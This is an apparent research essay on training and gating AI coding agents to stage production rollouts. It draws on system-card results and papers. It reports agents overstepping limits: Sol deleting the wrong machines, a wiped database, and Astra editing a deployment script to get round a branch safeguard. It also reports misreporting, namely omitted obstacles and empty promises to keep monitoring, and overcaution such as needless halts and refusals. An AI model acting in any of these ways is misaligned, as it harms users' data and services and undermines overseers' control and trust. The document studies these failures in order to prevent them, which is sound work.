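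OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious so that they would avoid destructive actions. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that the model could work more independently. The failure rate rose from 12% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "a scary place to see performance going backwards", though he approves of building the protection into the model. Sol did not have the extra instructions, so if OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with them, an increase of five percentage points is fairly small.

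Sol looks better on the combined score. An agent that refused to touch anything would get 1.00 for avoidance but zero on the combined score. GPT-5.5 did no damage but failed the task in 44% of runs (0.88 − 0.44), compared with 39% for Sol. GPT-5.5's whole lead in avoidance therefore comes from runs in which it failed the task. A test of staged rollouts would need the same two scores, because an agent could avoid causing outages by never deploying anything.

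### GPT-5.6 Sol and actions beyond the request

OpenAI also looked for kinds of damage it hadn't planned a test for. It took records of its own staff's coding sessions, cut each one off, and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. Another model simulated the results of their commands, so nothing real could break. A monitor then rated the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off monitoring. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model that had to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

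Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although both rarely did. OpenAI also describes a case from internal use. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (software-based computers that share physical hardware). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

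The simulated-user training doesn't obviously cover this mistake. Sol was cleaning up the wrong machines, not reverting an edit that got in its way. A staged approach would have helped a little. If Sol had cleaned up one machine and then checked with the user, it would have risked the work on one machine instead of three. But a deletion can't be rolled back, so the better response was to stop as soon as the names didn't match.

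OpenAI says such behavior generally comes from eagerness to finish, combined with the assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible, and it saw stronger effects when the instructions told the model to keep going. This fits the pressure experiments, in which agents broke rules to complete their tasks. Persistence is also useful in a rollout, since an agent has to wait through long observation windows, but a developer would want the agent to abandon the release when the canary fails.

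The system card advised users to supervise Sol's work, particularly in long sessions. Reports of deletions by Sol followed in July 2026. Hyrax (2026), in a news post that draws on TechCrunch, describes how Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, lost an entire production database. Lemos posted a screenshot in which Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

Integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together, often empty a database first so that every test starts from the same state. This is harmless on a database kept for testing. If Sol's account is right, it did the damage while checking its work, which is normally careful practice. Printing the name of the connected database before running the tests would probably have revealed the problem. However, a model can be wrong about what it did and why, so the account is weak evidence, and a trace of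 the commands would be much better.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI made broad changes for its next main model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on many worked examples of how the company's principles apply, including what common sense means for an agent. OpenAI also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up in other training tasks, and it added automatic monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever outside customers use Astra with tools.

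In one set of tests, the models worked in realistic office software for email, project management, sales and similar work. The instructions were ambiguous and some resources looked alike, but every task had a safe way to finish. The researchers ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the share of unintended outcomes.

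| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions in these tests, but it didn't reduce service disruptions for either model. The slight increases are probably noise. The results differ possibly because a model can recognize a deletion in advance and ask about it, while many changes that interrupt a service look routine. Most bad rollouts look routine too, so telling an agent to ask before doing something dangerous may not help much with them.

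The zeros also need some caution. As with observation windows, a model with no failures in n independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 tests.

Some of the better evidence that Astra's caution extends beyond its training comes from tests that OpenAI built after the training was complete. In one, the model has just run into an obstacle it should respect, such as an error denying it access, usually in a low-stakes situation. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is probably the most relevant of OpenAI's tests for rollouts, because a failed canary is also an obstacle to finishing a task. Astra's 19% is a large improvement but still far too high for an agent working on production.

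OpenAI repeated its simulation of internal coding sessions with 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at level 3 or above and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to explain by chance. Astra showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of continuations, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made it behave better than it would in real work. But when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

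In one of Astra's flagged cases, the user asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them straight from an unreviewed branch, a separate line of work on the code. The company's deployment script allowed releases to production only from the main branch, so Astra edited the script to permit an exception and then tried to deploy. Astra was doing what the user had asked, and because it deleted nothing, a test that checked only for lost data would have counted the run as safe. But the safeguard presumably existed to protect everyone who depended on the system, and one user's urgency didn't justify an agent rewriting it.

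Progress since GPT-6 Astra has been uneven. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Its main finding on alignment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz considers similar scores a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

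Failing to report obstacles would be a serious fault in a rollout. Suppose the monitoring for one region fails during a canary, and the agent reports only that the error rate in the other regions is normal. The person approving the next stage might conclude that the canary succeeded and release the change to a region that nobody can monitor.

### Anthropic's tests of destructive behavior

Anthropic has tested how often its models take destructive actions in production settings. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported smaller gains for its Codex models, but the companies used different tests, so their rates can't be compared directly.

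Mythos Preview did much worse when it had to take over a Claude Code session already under way. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of this part of the card, puts its rate of destructive behavior in these sessions at 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. That is about half the rate of Opus 4.6, whereas on the first test Mythos Preview failed about a tenth as often. The first test alone would therefore make the improvement look much larger than it was in resumed sessions.

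When the earlier steps of a session lead toward a destructive action, a model that takes over tends to continue toward it. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness when models inherited tasks in which another model had cheated. An agent that resumes a rollout at the 25% stage likewise inherits a trace of steps toward 100%, and it has to decide again whether to continue.

Anthropic's monitoring of actual use found much lower rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). But an agent produces many completions in one task, so the rate per task is more useful for judging an agent that makes production changes all day. If a task took 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of tasks would include a circumvention. The true figure could be well below this, since 0.01%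 is an upper limit and circumventions probably cluster in a few sessions.

Anthropic also studied the model's internal activity. A neural network represents a concept, such as caution, as a pattern of activity, which researchers can strengthen while the model is running. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened representations of caution, the model deliberated more. This suggests that caution is partly a general setting in the model and not only a list of forbidden commands. If so, it may be easier to extend to staged rollouts.

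However, an agent that deliberates more may not check more. It can think for a long time about a timeout change, conclude that the new value is sound, and apply it to all 40 servers. Jiang and Tang's self-reflection remedy likewise gave GPT-4o more opportunity to reason without making it more careful. A direct test would be to strengthen the same representations during a rollout task and count how often the agent changes one server first.

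Anthropic's cards also report that its models sometimes skipped quick verification steps in internal use. This is the closest behavior the company has reported to skipping a canary. The agent intends no harm but assumes something is true when it could have checked in seconds. An agent with this habit could still get a low score for destructive actions, because a skipped check does visible damage only when the assumption is false. If 5% of an agent's changes are bad, skipping the canary 20 times would cause one outage on average.

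### Whether this caution extends to rollouts

Deletion is usually visible in the command itself, so an agent can learn to stop and think before using commands that remove files or discard unsaved edits. But the danger in a rollout often comes from how far a change will spread. Setting a timeout to ten seconds is the same edit on one server as on 40, and it doesn't look destructive. Cloudflare's engineers deleted nothing on December 5 when they turned off a tool they didn't need. A model with perfect scores on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could have made the same change.

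Some of the behavior OpenAI trained for is directly useful in a rollout. Suppose an agent lowers the timeout on a canary server, and during the observation window a colleague raises the connection limit in the same settings file. The canary then fails. If the agent restores its saved copy of the file, it also undoes the colleague's change. An agent trained with simulated users has practiced noticing other people's edits, so it may be more likely to restore only the timeout.

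The same training could also cause problems if the model generalizes too broadly from it. The model was rewarded for not reverting changes, but a rollback requires reverting one. An agent that hesitates to undo anything might leave a failing version on the canary while it asks for permission. Developers who use this kind of training should therefore include cases where reverting is correct, and check that the model still reverts quickly when its own change causes a problem.

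OpenAI has begun to measure two other habits that are relevant to staged rollouts. The first is asking for confirmation when the task is already clear, which OpenAI counts as a way of avoiding work. A canary can reduce the need for such questions, because the agent can learn from real traffic whether a change is safe instead of asking someone to guess. The second is promising to keep monitoring something, or to come back later, without any means of doing so. An agent that has just released a canary could easily make this promise at the end of a session. OpenAI found that Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5, but the few that remained were subtle and often appeared only in the final message.

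The evidence gives some reason for optimism about training, but less about whether its effects transfer to other destructive actions. Astra improved on tests that OpenAI wrote after training it, including some unrelated to overwritten files. But Sol was also trained against overwriting, and it still wiped the wrong machines. Both observations compare models that differ in many ways, so neither isolates the effect of a particular kind of training on a particular habit.

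A fairly small experiment could do that. Researchers could test one model before and after training against destructive actions, giving both versions the 40-server timeout task and a command that changes every server at once. They would count the runs in which the agent tried one server first and read its error rate before continuing. If the share of these runs rose from 10% to 20%, about 200 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. If the share didn't rise, developers would need practice tasks in which a change that deletes nothing does harm by reaching too many servers too soon.

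## Building a training set of staged rollouts

Nobody seems to have published a training set of staged rollouts. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 on language models that help run networks and computer systems. It found fairly strong evidence on agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that change configurations. The design described here therefore combines methods that researchers have tested on other habits, but the combination itself is untested.

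### Research on training agents to follow procedures

The closest experiment is in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). The researchers wrote procedures as rules that a program can check against a trace, for example that the agent must cite a source after every search. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

The compliance score made up half of the reward for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Answer correctness and similarity to a reference trace made up a quarter each. The training set had only 300 examples, most of which needed three to seven tool calls. On 39 tasks from two procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

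Elkoussy and Perez also tested seven larger models without training them, and all seven did worst on the order of their steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. An agent that changes 40 servers before reading the metrics makes the same kind of mistake. However, the tools in this experiment only did simple arithmetic, the rules didn't cover timing, and each procedure was fixed before the run. In a rollout, the agent has to wait, and its next step depends on what the metrics show.

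Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained a small model on about 6,000 demonstrations of careful office work, mixed with 15,000 public examples of tool use. Before training, the model deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in 498 office tasks, and afterward it never did. But in an online shop whose tools hadn't appeared in training, unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks, depending on which public examples were in the mix. The model had apparently tied the habit of confirming to the names of the office tools. A training set in which every rollout uses the same command could fail in the same way, so the demonstrations should cover many tools, including shells, cloud consoles and database clients.

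Other researchers have trained models on related skills. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent trained on 50,000 question-and-answer pairs to judge how far a network has recovered from an incident. *AOI* (2026) trains a model to diagnose cloud faults, partly by turning failed attempts into corrected examples. In *FM SO.P* (2026), a model learns basic terminology before complex reasoning about operating procedures, and it understands those procedures as well as a model about ten times its size. However well an agent understands a procedure, though, it can still skip a step when carrying it out.

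### One demonstration: a connection pool on 40 hosts

A connection pool is a set of open database connections that a program reuses instead of opening a new one for each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the pool's maximum size from 20 connections to 30 on each of 40 hosts. Each host handles about 300 requests a minute and normally fails 0.2% of them.

The agent first looks up the database's connection limit, which is 1,500. Forty full pools of 30 would use 1,200, so the change fits. The first stages of the rollout wouldn't reveal a pool size that was too large. If the user had asked for pools of 50, the rollout would look healthy with one or even four hosts changed, but with full pools the database would run out of connections at about the 24th host.

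Before it changes anything, the agent writes its plan and halt rule in a change log:

- Change 1 host, then 4, then all 40, and wait ten minutes at each stage.
- Halt and return to 20 connections if the changed hosts' error rate is more than 0.5 percentage points above that of the unchanged hosts, or if their response time is more than 20% longer.
- Also halt if the whole service fails more than 1% of requests, or if the database has more than 1,350 open connections.
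- Don't continue while any metric is missing or the changed hosts have handled fewer than 2,000 requests.

The absolute limits in the third rule are needed at the last stage, when there is no control group left. The invented trace continues like this:

| Time | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | Runs `set-config --hosts web-01 pool_max=30` | Applied to 1 host |
| 14:03 | Runs `wake-me --at 14:13` and ends its turn | Wake-up scheduled |
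| 14:13 | Reads the metrics since 14:03 | Changed host: 7 of 3,012 requests failed (0.23%), 182 ms. Other 39: 240 of 117,310 failed (0.20%), 185 ms. Database: 790 connections |
| 14:14 | Logs its decision, changes three more hosts, schedules a wake-up for 14:24 | Applied to 3 hosts |
| 14:24 | Reads the metrics since 14:14 | Changed hosts: 27 of 12,050 failed (0.22%), 181 ms. Other 36: 217 of 108,200 failed (0.20%), 186 ms. Database: 815 connections |
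| 14:25 | Logs its decision, changes the last 36 hosts, schedules a wake-up for 14:35 | Applied to 36 hosts |
| 14:35 | Reads the metrics since 14:25 | All hosts: 243 of 120,400 failed (0.20%), 179 ms. Database: 1,130 connections |
| 14:36 | Closes the log and reports to the user | Entry saved |

The log entry for the first decision could read: "Stage 1 of 3, web-01 only, 14:03 to 14:13. Errors 0.23%, limit 0.70%. Response time 182 ms, limit 222 ms. Database 790 connections, limit 1,350. No metrics missing. Continuing to 4 hosts. To undo, set pool_max=20 on web-01." If the session ended here, another session could use the log to take over.

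The limits suit the amount of traffic. With 3,000 requests, a fault that raises the error rate from 0.2% to 1% would break the error limit about 95% of the time, while a change without faults would almost never break it.

### The loss, and how imitation can fail

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ log π(action | history)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated action, given everything earlier in the trace. In practice the sum runs over tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3.

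The sum counts only the agent's own tokens, as in Kovalenko and Redchych's training. The model can use the metrics in the history, but it isn't trained to predict them. If the sum included them, training would reward the model for producing plausible readings, and it might then invent readings during a real rollout.

The loss has a serious weakness when most rollouts succeed. Suppose 95% of the examples end with a decision to continue. A model that ignores the metrics and always continues is right 95% of the time, yet it lets every bad release through. If it gives "continue" a probability of 0.95 whatever the readings are, its average loss per decision is

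−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Learning to read the metrics can therefore reduce the loss by only 0.20 per decision. The rest of the trace contains hundreds of tokens of commands and log entries, so a model could imitate the form of a staged rollout very well without learning what the readings are for.

A command that fetches the metrics is weak evidence that the metrics affected the agent's decision, because agents tend to overlook what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents in environments that contained a ready-made solution to the task. On one benchmark, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of those runs, though some may have thought that using it would be cheating.

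### Pairs that differ only in the readings

Paired examples make the shortcut much less effective. In the connection-pool rollout, both examples in a pair would be identical up to the first reading. In one, web-01 has failed 7 of 3,012 requests, and the agent continues. In the other, it has failed 48, or 1.6%, so the agent sets the pool back to 20 and halts. With equal numbers of each, a model that ignores the readings is right only half the time, and its average loss can't fall below 0.69 per decision. The model therefore gains more than three times as much from reading the metrics as it did before.

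The pairs can get harder as the set grows. One pair might compare 20 failures, just within the limit, with 24, just over it. Other pairs can keep the 48 failures and change the rule. For example, continuing would be correct if the agent had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of two percentage points. The model then has to compare the readings with the rule it wrote, not with a general idea of a bad error rate.

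Both examples in such a pair show correct conduct. Another approach shows the model a good and a bad action after the same history and trains it to avoid the bad one. Training on good examples alone seems the safer starting point. Kovalenko and Redchych tried three versions of the good-and-bad approach, and none of the resulting models completed more held-out tasks than a model trained further on only good examples. One version, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, cut unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop from 24 to 5, but the share of tasks completed fell by 16.6 percentage points.

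### The situations the set has to cover

The training set needs more than healthy and regressed canaries. The table lists seven branches with an example of each. The examples come from the first stage of the connection-pool rollout, except the trivial change, which is a separate request.

| Branch | What the agent sees | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Canary 0.23% errors, control 0.20% | Continue to 4 hosts |
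| Regressed | Canary 1.6%, control 0.20% | Roll back and halt |
| Inconclusive | Light traffic, with 600 canary requests in ten minutes | Wait about 24 more minutes, until 2,000 have arrived |
| Metrics missing | No data from web-01 | Look for another source, and roll back if there is none |
| Both groups degraded | Canary 4.1%, control 4.0% | Roll back, see whether both recover, and tell the person in charge |
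| User demands immediate release | "Put it everywhere now" | Explain the risk and offer shorter stages, and skip them only if someone with the authority agrees |
| Trivial change | A typo in a comment that no program reads | Change all 40 hosts at once |

When both groups are degraded, the change may be affecting both through a shared database, or the cause may be unrelated. Rolling back one host takes little effort and helps distinguish these cases.

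The demand for immediate release probably needs the most examples, since Zhao and colleagues found that claims of authority cut compliance more than deadlines did. Paired examples help here too. In one, a manager wants the change live before a 3 p.m. presentation. In the other, the history is the same except that the person leading the response to an ongoing attack has approved skipping the stages. Without the second example, the model might learn to resist every urgent request.

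The training set needs a careful definition of a trivial change, because Cloudflare's change of December 5 looked harmless. The demonstrations could skip the canary only when the agent has checked that no running program reads the changed file. A useful pair of demonstrations would fix the same typo in two files, where saving one of them restarts the server.

Published safety training often gives the agent only a few cautious options. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to plan, check the plan, and then either act or refuse. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the agent to pause and ask for confirmation on a class of sensitive requests. For many production changes, trying the change on one host is more useful than refusing or asking.

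The mix of branches also affects how often the trained agent halts. If half of the examples end in a halt, the agent may learn to halt far more often than real changes warrant. Suppose 5% of real changes are bad, and the agent halts for all of them and for 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 rollouts it would halt 145 times, 95 of them needlessly. Adding healthy rollouts should reduce the needless halts, but adding too many would bring back the shortcut of always continuing.

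### Producing the demonstrations

Writing thousands of traces by hand would be slow, so *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives a stronger "teacher" agent a written procedure to use while doing the tasks, and another model checks the results. The researchers then leave the procedure out of the training examples, so the trained agent has to infer the right behavior from the task.

This would work well for rollouts. The teacher would see the instructions for staging, but the request in the finished example would be only for 30 connections on all 40 hosts. If every example began with a request for a canary, the model might learn to use one only when someone asks.

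It helps to choose the branch before generating the trace. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first decided which steps an agent would leave undone, then had a model write a matching trace. This gave them 40,000 examples for training a model to find missing safety steps, and nobody had to label the traces afterward. For rollouts, the developer would put a fault into a simulated service, let the teacher run the rollout, and keep the trace only if the teacher halted in time.

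Traces that are careful from the beginning are probably worth the extra effort. The alternative is to take records of agents that changed every host at once, delete the worst steps and train on the rest. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested a similar idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on bad traces after another model had removed the harmful actions, and concluded that removing them was not enough.

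### Simulated waiting

The demonstration includes 30 minutes of waiting, so 10,000 practice rollouts would include 5,000 hours of it. A simulated clock can skip most of that. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an environment that queues future events by time. An event can have a fixed time or follow another event, for example "errors begin eight minutes after the change". An agent that checks the metrics only two minutes after that change sees nothing wrong and lets a bad release through.

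*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) combines a queue with a clock that runs in real time while the agent works and jumps ahead when nothing is happening. Programs that read the system time get the simulated time, and wake-ups that the agent schedules run on the same clock. The system can fit a month of events into a few hours. In the connection-pool rollout, the clock would jump from 14:03 to 14:13 as soon as the agent ended its turn. A command that slept for ten minutes might still take ten real minutes, because it would count as work.

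The correct wait has to vary between tasks. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, simulated a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs under shared management. The agents had to guess when an operation would finish, and the score, where lower is better, was

score = number of checks × exp(delay / true duration)

The three operations took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. An agent that checked a 45-second operation once, 15 seconds after it had finished, would score about 1.4. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time and still got a competitive score. A training set in which ten minutes is always the right wait would also reward using a fixed wait. The model should therefore see cases such as a host with only 30 requests a minute, where collecting 3,000 requests takes 100 minutes, and show its calculation.

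The models received feedback on earlier attempts but no training. They also waited for operations with a definite end, whereas an agent staging a rollout has to choose how long its observation window lasts.

### Graders that read the trace

A grader for staged rollouts has to read the trace, as the auditor in MAC-Bench does. With timestamps and a list of hosts, a program can check that the agent:

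- wrote the halt rule before the first change;
- changed only the planned hosts at each stage;
- read metrics covering the full observation window before going further;
- made the decision that its halt rule required;
- recorded the same figures in the log as the monitoring returned.

A language model would be a weaker grader for these points because skipped steps are hard to spot. Feng and colleagues examined programming runs in which GLM-5.3's work passed the functional tests. The model had left out a necessary safety step in 56.9% of these runs and done something forbidden in 30.0%. The best of 14 models they tested found only 49% of the missing steps, and their own trained model found 57.5%. Those steps varied from task to task, but the steps of a rollout are known in advance, so a program can check for them directly and leave only vaguer questions to a model, such as whether the final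 report was honest.

If the five checks in Elkoussy and Perez's score have equal weight, an agent that waits two minutes instead of ten still gets 0.8, and a speed bonus could make the shorter wait the best strategy. Partial credit is useful early in reinforcement learning, when the model rarely gets everything right, but later the grader should give zero to any run that enlarges the canary too soon. The practice tasks should also come in pairs with different readings, because otherwise an agent that always waits and then continues would pass most of them.

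### Later training can weaken the habit

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. Rewards for finishing those tasks could weaken the agent's habit of rolling out changes in stages. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar loss. Models had learned to turn harmful requests into harmless searches, but reinforcement learning on question answering gradually undid this. Penalizing search queries that moved in a harmful direction restored the earlier level of safety.

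*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite, so erosion isn't inevitable. But both papers concern safety in general, and a habit that adds half an hour to a task may be more fragile than one that adds no time. A sensible precaution is to keep some staged rollouts among the later practice tasks and repeat the rollout test after each round of training.

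### The cost of excessive caution

An agent can also learn to be careful where care is useless. Waiting thirty minutes to test a risky change is reasonable, but doing the same for 20 typo fixes a day would mean ten hours of waiting. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, found such work to be widespread in eight models and unrelated to how capable they were, so better models won't necessarily do less of it.

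Training a model to be cautious can have unwanted side effects. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced 10% of their own training tasks with ones where the right tool was missing and the model should decline. The model stopped inventing senders who had never written, but in the online shop it did less overall and asked for confirmation less often, so unconfirmed destructive actions rose from 24 to 42. Their public data, which contained many refusals, caused a bigger problem. A model trained on it made no tool call in 374 of 400 simple programming prompts that required one, usually saying that it had no access to the tool it had just been given.

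*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes a more precise remedy. The researchers replayed successful traces and marked the first action that went beyond what the task required. They trained the model to prefer submitting its work at that point. They also included pairs in which submitting would have skipped a required check, so the model didn't just learn to check less. On 48 test tasks, the rate of disproportionate checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 to 90 seconds. Training on pairs from random points reduced the rate only to 67.7%.

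In a rollout, one such point comes when the observation window ends with healthy readings. The agent should then continue, since waiting another ten minutes to be safe would waste time. If the readings are just as healthy but only three minutes of the window have passed, it should keep waiting. A pair made from these two moments would teach the agent to finish its planned wait and then move on. But the checking rate was still nearly 59% after training, so developers shouldn't expect a small set of pairs to solve the problem.

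### Written instructions at run time

Many teams prefer writing instructions to training a model. According to *SOPRAG* (2026), most research on operating procedures likewise uses them to guide or control the agent while it works. This can be very effective. *StepFly* (2025), a system in which agents follow troubleshooting guides, succeeded about 94% of the time with GPT-4.1, now an old model.

General instructions are less reliable. Developers often put them in a context file, which an agent reads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared real context files with the changes that agents then made. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. A team can't assume that agents will consistently follow a line about canaries, so it has to test whether they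 do.

The wording of an instruction can also lead an agent to ask for confirmation instead of staging a change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to get confirmation before it modifies shared infrastructure. An agent following them would ask before changing the connection pool, but after getting approval, it could still change all 40 hosts at once.

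Developers can use past mistakes to improve an agent's instructions without training the model. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives short rules from records of coding agents that misbehaved and loads the relevant ones before each instruction. Runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, while successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The main drawback was that agents refused too much. The rise in completion makes the result more encouraging than a fall in misbehavior alone, though more than a quarter of the runs were still abnormal.

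Instructions take little effort to write, and a team can change them in a minute. Training takes more, but it could still work when nobody has written an instruction or when the instruction is far back in a long trace. The two suit different kinds of knowledge. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), which trains company rules into a model so that they don't have to be in every prompt, separates factual, behavioral and conditional rules. The database's limit of 1,500 connections is a fact that may change next month, so it belongs in a file. Writing the halt rule first is a behavior, and not continuing while a metric is missing is a conditional rule. Both apply almost everywhere, so they are better candidates for training.

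### A held-out test

The test should use services, tools and faults that aren't in the training set. Kovalenko and Redchych's model completed 99% of tasks like those it had trained on, and only the unfamiliar shop showed that it had become less careful. The test could reasonably have 300 tasks: 100 risky changes with a fault that the canary can reveal, 100 sound risky changes, and 100 trivial changes. Every task would include a command that can change all hosts at once, and no request would mention stages. Half of the requests would pressure the agent to hurry.

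There are four main measures:

- **Risky changes staged:** the share of the 200 risky changes that the agent applied to a small part first, with a reading before it went further.
- **Correct halts:** the share of the 100 faulty changes that the agent stopped and rolled back before they reached every host.
- **Needless halts:** the share of the 100 sound risky changes that it stopped.
- **Time added:** the median simulated time beyond an immediate release, with separate figures for risky and trivial changes.

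No single measure is enough, as four imaginary agents show.

| Agent | Risky changes staged | Correct halts | Needless halts | Time added to a sound risky change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every host at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| Stages but always continues | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30 minutes |
| Stages but always halts | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never finishes |
| Stages and follows its halt rule | 100% | 95% or more | Near 0% | 30 minutes |

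The researchers would run the original model and the trained one, each with and without a written instruction to stage risky changes. If the original model with the instruction does as well as the trained model without it, the training probably isn't worth doing. If a model correctly halted 90 of 100 faulty changes, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so detecting small differences between versions would require more tasks.

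The developers must not have access to the tasks while they improve the model. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that once someone has used a test result to change a system, that test is no longer fresh for the new version. A second round of training would need new tasks.

Leaving one branch out of the training set, as Elkoussy and Perez did with two of their procedures, would also be informative. The best one to omit is the case where both groups are degraded. An agent that has only learned to compare two numbers would see 4.1% and 4.0% and continue the rollout, while one that has learned the purpose of the comparison should notice that the whole service is degraded.

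## Release gates outside the agent: CloudKitchens and STRATUS

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes skip a stage, so a company can also build the stages into the system around it. A release gate is a control outside the agent that can stop a change from going further, such as a release pipeline that runs the canary itself.

A gate's main advantage is that it works the same way whichever model the agent runs on. A trained habit may weaken with the next model, as when OpenAI's scores for avoiding destructive actions fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Deadlines and messages from someone claiming to be the chief executive don't affect a gate either. Engineers can also test the gate directly by giving it a release they know is broken.

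The best evidence for this approach comes from human operators. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues) describes how Google protects the networks inside its data centers. At least 58% of outages in these networks since 2018 came from management operations, such as upgrades and repairs. Engineers already knew the good practices, but dozens of teams struggled to follow them consistently. Google therefore built a thin "regulation" layer, the only software that can make management changes to the live network. Before an upgrade, for example, a planning tool must ask the layer to move traffic off the affected equipment, and the layer blocks the request if too little capacity would remain. The layer also limits how many zones can be changed at once.

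Total incident duration, adjusted for network size, fell by 82% over five years. Liu and colleagues credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was their main investment in reliability. They also judged that it could have prevented or reduced 84% of the relevant past outages. Such estimates depend heavily on which outages are counted. Wolafka (2019) described a broader Google program that requires every production change to come from automation, pass a software check or use audited emergency access, and put the share of outages that could be prevented or reduced at about 13%.

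### How CloudKitchens compares old and new instances

CloudKitchens, whose software processes food orders in real time, built its own canary system. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen write that AI tools produce more and more of the company's code. Careful human inspection has so far kept quality from falling, but they expect companies to need lighter ways of stopping bad code if the trend continues.

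Bad deployments triggered well over 75% of CloudKitchens' outages, and finding and reversing the faulty one could take more than an hour. The company later spread its services over three regions and made each release wait 60 minutes before moving to the next region. Engineers could then stop a bad release after it had reached a third of the traffic, but only if they noticed the problem. Many bad releases still reached the third region undetected because the stages had no reliable check.

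The current system divides a service's running copies, called instances, into three groups. The main group keeps running the old version. For each release, the system starts a canary group with the new version and a baseline group with the old one. The baseline is a freshly started control group, as Spinnaker recommends. The system then compares the canary and baseline on the same metrics, such as response times, failed requests and memory use. It rolls back soon after a check fails but waits for a longer analysis before continuing the release.

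Another program finds each service and sets up standard metrics and alerts for it, so a new service gets basic monitoring even if the coding agent that wrote it didn't add any.

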